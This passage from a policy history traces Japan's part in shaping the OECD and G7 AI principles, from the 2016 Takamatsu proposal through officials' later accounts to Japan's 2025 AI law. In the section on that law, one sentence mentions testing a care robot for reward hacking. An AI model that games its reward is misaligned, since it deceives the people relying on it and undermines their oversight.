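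The resemblance doesn't show that the OECD went back to MIC's draft. The OECD's background note attributes the revisions to technological and policy developments, including generative AI. The 2024 revision also added subjects that had little to do with the 2017 draft, such as disinformation and environmental sustainability. Its call for "interoperable" governance was about making different countries' rules work together, while MIC's collaboration principle was about the AI systems themselves.

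Japan had a prominent place in the revision process. It chaired the 2024 Council meeting, where MIC's minister led the session on AI. By 2023, Nishigata was a vice-chair of WP-AIGO, the permanent working party that helped prepare the revisions, though the OECD's note doesn't list any individual's contribution.

### How much influence Japan had

OECD officials support the view that Japan put AI on the organisation's agenda. Perset said so in 2019, only three years after the event, and explained how it happened. A slide in the OECD's *AISIS outcomes* from the same year puts the G7 meeting in Japan first in a list of the organisation's work on AI. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told the Japanese magazine Japan Spotlight in March 2024 that the work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". He may have been being polite, but his account agrees with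 the earlier ones.

The OECD's formal histories give Japan less credit. Both the background note to the Recommendation and the timeline on the OECD's AI website start with the November 2016 forum and omit Takamatsu. This is compatible with Perset's account, since an institution's list of its own activities need not explain who asked for them. But it makes the version given by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications look a little too simple. The ministry's *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024) says that the OECD began to study AI "in response to Japan's recommendations". Japan's encouragement was probably important to the timing, but interest in AI was growing quickly, and the OECD might well have taken up the subject within a year or two anyway.

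The claim about wording is harder to support. In a 2021 lecture, Sudoh said that the 2017 draft guidelines and 2018 draft utilization principles of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) "were utilized by" the OECD Recommendation, according to an English summary in MIC's *Global Forum on AI Network Society* (2021). Sudoh had roles in both MIC's Conference and AIGO, so he was in a good position to know, but he also had a stake in the answer. The summary doesn't identify any passage that the OECD used. Since Sudoh and Hirano took part in AIGO, the group probably considered the drafts, and "utilized" may be true in that sense.

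Overlapping vocabulary is weak evidence that MIC's proposal influenced the OECD's AI principles, because MIC and the OECD had an older source in common. MIC's 2016 paper had proposed using the OECD's privacy and security guidelines as a reference, and the preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites OECD instruments on both subjects. The OECD's privacy guidelines had included principles of accountability, openness and security since 1980.

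Many other groups were writing AI principles. The engineering association IEEE launched its initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016, the month of the Takamatsu meeting. In December 2017 it published the second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose themes included transparency and accountability. IEEE also had a member in AIGO. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the 23 Asilomar principles, named after the California conference centre where researchers had discussed them. They covered safety, privacy and human control and, unlike MIC's principles, called for economic benefits to be widely shared.

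The European Commission had two officials in AIGO and its own expert group on AI, which published draft ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019. The OECD's Recommendation also uses "trustworthy AI" as a central term. The OECD committee approved its draft in March, before the final European guidelines appeared, but the December version was available in time to influence it.

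Japan's list of April 2016 predates the published principles of all three groups. This supports Japan's claim to have been among the first governments to raise the subject internationally, but it doesn't show that later lists were based on Japan's. If the OECD had worked mainly from MIC's text, the clearest signs would be collaboration and user assistance, but neither became an OECD principle.

At the 2021 forum, Hirano suggested that Japan could contribute to the OECD and G20 principles because its preference for soft law lay midway between European precaution and the American preference for freer development. European governments and the United States did both accept the OECD's non-binding text. But OECD recommendations are always non-binding, so that form may owe as much to the organisation as to Japan.

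## How Nishigata told the history in 2023

By October 2023 Nishigata was back at MIC, as director of a Telecommunications Bureau division that dealt with internet governance, telecommunications companies and data centres. That month Japan hosted the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. On 10 October he spoke there at workshop 196, a panel on turning AI principles into action, and traced the history of those principles from Takamatsu onwards.

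The record of his talk is poor. The workshop's official page, the Internet Governance Forum's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023), includes a discussion report that attributes nothing to him by name, and no official transcript has turned up. The available text is a machine transcript on an internet policy website, Digital Watch's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023). A row of full stops replaces the opening of his talk, and the transcript calls Sanae Takaichi, a woman, "Mr. Takaichi". The automatic summary on the same page is even less reliable, because it dates the start of the Hiroshima AI Process to 2016 instead of 2023. The safest evidence is the transcript read alongside his slides.

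### From Takamatsu to the OECD

Nishigata began with Japan's initiative in 2016, which his slides list as "Initiated the G7 Discussion on AI". He told the panel that Takaichi had proposed talking about AI's risks and opportunities and what to do next, and that Japan wanted common principles for the new technology. The G7 ministers' own account supports him, since in 2017 they traced their debate to Takamatsu. But Clara Neppel of IEEE told the same panel that her organisation had started at about the same time.

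He then said that the proposal was "very well received" by the G7. That fairly describes the mood, though only Germany and Italy joined Japan's study and the G7 adopted none of the eight principles. Nishigata did not claim otherwise, and was more careful than Takaichi, who had written in January 2017 that the principles "were accepted".

Next, by his account, the Japanese government "decided to ask the OECD to continue the work further". Karine Perset's 2019 account agrees. But Nishigata's account simplifies the order of events. Takaichi had reportedly wanted the OECD involved even before the Takamatsu meeting, so the G7's good response was probably not Japan's only reason for asking the OECD.

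Nishigata next turned to the OECD principles, which he correctly dated to 2019. He presented them himself because the OECD's speaker, Gallia Daor, had no slides. He called this sequence "the whole history of what we have now", but it leaves out the expert group, the negotiations between member governments and the many other bodies that were writing AI principles by 2018. He did not claim that the OECD had borrowed Japan's wording.

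Finally, he described the G20's AI principles of 2019 as a "kind of copy" of the OECD's. His MIC colleague Yoichi Iida had said much the same in Berlin. Both credited the OECD with the text, although Japan had chaired the G20.

### An ageing country that needs machines

Nishigata also offered a motive. He said Japan's population is ageing and the country needs "more machines" to sustain its economy and even daily life, so it is "very much friendly to the AI". He added that Japan recognised something "unsightly" in the technology, but that word is probably a mishearing of "uncertainty", which appears in a summary of his remarks at another session.

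Ageing is a plausible reason for Japan's general attitude to AI, and officials still give it. In October 2025 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry justified a planned strategy on AI robotics by citing the labour shortage caused by population decline, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025). It is less certain that ageing motivated MIC in 2016. None of the eight principles concerns labour or old age, and Nishigata introduced the point by asking the audience to think about "what Japan is right now". He may have been explaining Japan's position in 2023 and applying the same explanation to 2016.

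The need for machines is also more a reason to promote AI than to write principles for it. It supports writing principles if people will only accept robots and automated services that they trust, but Nishigata did not make this argument explicitly. Building that trust was one of the stated aims of MIC's 2019 guidelines.

The next speaker, Suzanne Akkabaoui, an adviser to Egypt's communications minister, showed how much the argument depends on a country's demography. She said that Egypt, unlike Japan, was a very young society where people worried about AI taking their jobs. Its AI strategy therefore included the principle that AI should enhance human labour, not replace it. Neither Japan's eight principles nor its later guidelines included such a principle.

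### What he left out

Neither the slides nor the surviving transcript mentions the Draft AI R&D Guidelines of 2017 or the AI Utilization Guidelines of 2019. The slides go straight from Takamatsu to the OECD principles. Two are headed "Photos from Takamatsu, 2016" and captioned with the title of Japan's one-page proposal. Unless Nishigata mentioned the guidelines in the lost opening, a listener in Kyoto would have learned that Japan made a proposal and that the OECD produced principles, but not that MIC spent the years between working on a much longer text of its own.

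Nishigata may have left this out for lack of time, since he was one of nine speakers in a 90-minute session. The omission also makes his history easier to defend because, unlike Osamu Sudoh's claim that the OECD "utilized" the ministry's drafts, his account doesn't depend on finding borrowed passages.

Nishigata also said little about himself. In the transcript, he attributed what was done in 2016 to "Japan", "the minister" and "the Japanese government". He did say "we started a discussion at the G7", but an official speaking for the host government would say "we" whether or not he had attended.

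### Takamatsu and Hiroshima

Japan next held the G7 presidency in 2023, and its digital and technology ministers' meeting took place in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April, exactly seven years after the Takamatsu meeting. Officials had prepared to discuss how different countries' AI rules could work together. But generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) had become a public concern since late 2022, and the ministers added a paragraph to their declaration recognising a need to take stock of the technology's opportunities and challenges "in the near term".

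Nishigata described what followed as an "escalation to the leaders". At their summit in Hiroshima in May, the leaders changed "in the near term" to "immediately" and told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process for discussions by the end of the year. They listed copyright, transparency and disinformation among the possible topics. As in 2016, the G7 asked the OECD for help, this time with a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. When Nishigata spoke in October, G7 officials were still working on their own report to the leaders, and a code of conduct for organisations was one of the goals.

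Near the end of the workshop, an audience member from the games company Roblox asked whether the Hiroshima process would produce principles. Nishigata replied that Japan had "initiated the discussion" in 2016, but that the Hiroshima process was "G7's collective effort". It also had a narrower subject, generative AI and the foundation models behind it, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses.

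The contrast is mostly right. In 2016 Japan wrote a list of principles that most of the G7 did not take up, while in 2023 all the leaders ordered the work and their officials negotiated the result. But "collective" is also a tactful word for a host to use, since Japan chaired the process and named it after Hiroshima. At another session that week, Microsoft's Owen Larter credited Japanese leadership for the code of conduct.

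Nishigata added that the G7 discussion had shifted and mentioned "voluntary commitment", but the transcript is too garbled to tell which period the phrase referred to. If he meant that the G7 was moving away from voluntary measures, the outcome doesn't support that, because the code of conduct it agreed later in 2023 is also voluntary.

### Iida's version

Iida gave much the same account at another Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025. By then he had left his MIC post and was chairing the OECD's Digital Policy Committee. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), he said Japan started the international discussion in 2016 with a proposal at the G7 "and also OECD", and that this proposal "led to" the OECD principles.

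Iida's claim is stronger than Nishigata's. In Nishigata's history, Japan asked the OECD to continue the work after Takamatsu, and the OECD did so before the principles were produced. Iida left out this step and described the proposal as going to both organisations from the beginning. He may be right about the timing, because he chaired the G7's working group in 2016. But "led to" suggests that there would have been no principles without Japan, and the evidence doesn't show that. His summary was also quick and imprecise in places. For instance, he dated the enactment of the European Union's AI Act to 2023, but the EU adopted it in 2024.

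In other respects, Iida gave others more credit. His history included UNESCO, the European Commission and the United Nations, and he said that Japan had "learned quite a lot" from the OECD principles. Like Nishigata, he didn't mention MIC's own guidelines. He also covered later developments in the Hiroshima process. The G7 had added a framework under which companies report on how they follow the code of conduct, and the OECD published the first 20 reports on 22 April 2025.

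### "Too early" to legislate

Nishigata also discussed innovation and regulation in Kyoto. He said Japan thought it was "too early to introduce the legislation" because the country wanted to see more of what AI could do first. He said Japan respected the EU, which was then negotiating its AI Act. Other MIC officials had a similar emphasis that week. Iida opened a session on generative AI by saying the session would focus mainly on the opportunities, according to captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023).

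If the EU legislated and Japan did not, companies working in both would face two systems. Nishigata's answer was interoperability, where countries keep different rules but make them compatible enough that a company needn't start again in each country. For example, if a Japanese firm tests a hiring program for bias under voluntary guidelines at home, and European regulators recognise the testing method, the firm can use its results there too. The G7 ministers' action plan, which Nishigata quoted at length in his slides, proposed a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and "potential certification schemes". MIC's own panel had dropped the idea of certification in 2017.

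Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council of Europe's talks on an AI treaty, told the panel that airlines follow much the same rules worldwide, while countries set their own speed limits and even drive on different sides of the road. His point was that how far countries need to harmonize AI rules depends on the use. He also mentioned that Japan had been in the treaty talks from the beginning, so its reluctance to legislate at home did not extend to every binding agreement.

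Neppel, by contrast, thought that uncertainty burdened companies most, and that they expected the legal certainty only regulation could provide. She also thought that private companies should not be responsible for protecting democracy and the rule of law. Interoperability doesn't really answer either point. It can save a company from repeating a test, but it doesn't settle which uses of AI a country should forbid, and a firm that sells in Europe has to meet the European standard whatever Japan decides. The size of the burden is also disputed. At Iida's 2025 session, Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission estimated that the AI Act would leave 80 to 85% of AI systems unaffected, though the estimate gives little indication of the cost to companies that make the rest.

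Nishigata returned to these themes the next morning at the forum's Policy Network on AI. He was not on the advertised list of speakers, and Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls him "Nobuo". That page has only a machine-made summary of his remarks, so it indicates his topics but not his exact words. He apparently described AI as a moving target and wanted any treaty to leave each government room to adapt it. He also supported a code of conduct for the private sector and mentioned G7 discussions about watermarking AI-generated material so that people can recognise it. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which used the same software for its report, adds that he thought the network's work could bring the perspectives of poorer countries into the G7.

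### Japan's AI law of 2025

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, 19 months after Nishigata called legislation premature. The law mainly promotes AI. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to adopt a national plan and prepare guidelines in line with international norms. The government can also look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and give advice and guidance to those responsible. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, but the law has no fines for those that don't.

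Japan's AI law also does not ban particular uses of AI or require companies to get approval before they sell a system, as the EU's AI Act does for some uses. The maker of a care robot would still have to obey Japan's ordinary product safety laws, but the AI law would not require the company to test for reward hacking or keep records of what the robot learned. Japan still relies on voluntary guidance for these matters.

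The law therefore departs less from Nishigata's position than you might expect from its date. He had said that Japan was not ready to legislate "yet", and when it did legislate, the law put little new burden on business. Iida said in June 2025 that the law had "a lot of reflections" of the OECD principles, but he didn't name any provisions.

The Cabinet adopted the first plan under the law on 23 December 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) lists "Leading AI Governance" third of four policy headings in a draft revision of June 2026, after faster deployment and stronger development. Even so, governance is more prominent than it used to be. Ichikawa found that Japan's 2022 AI strategy had very few references to governance compared with other countries' strategies of the time, despite all of Japan's work on it abroad.

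### Takaichi and Nishigata since then

Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. On 12 May 2026, ten years after Takamatsu, she met the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, in Tokyo and agreed a plan for cooperation on economic security. The plan includes work on "trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Expand Economic Security Cooperation with OECD* (2026). Takaichi had wanted the OECD as a partner in 2016 too. AI now appears beside supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals, as a matter of national security as well as of principles for developers.

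There is no known public statement by Nishigata on this history after October 2023, and his current post is unknown. He had probably left his 2023 job by October 2024, when Hajime Onga gave a talk on data centres as head of what appears to be the same division, according to Onga's slides for an internet providers' meeting in Kanazawa. The OECD's undated biography, *Nobuhisa Nishigata*, lists him as a senior planning officer at MIC, but it seems to describe the job he took when he returned from Paris in 2021.
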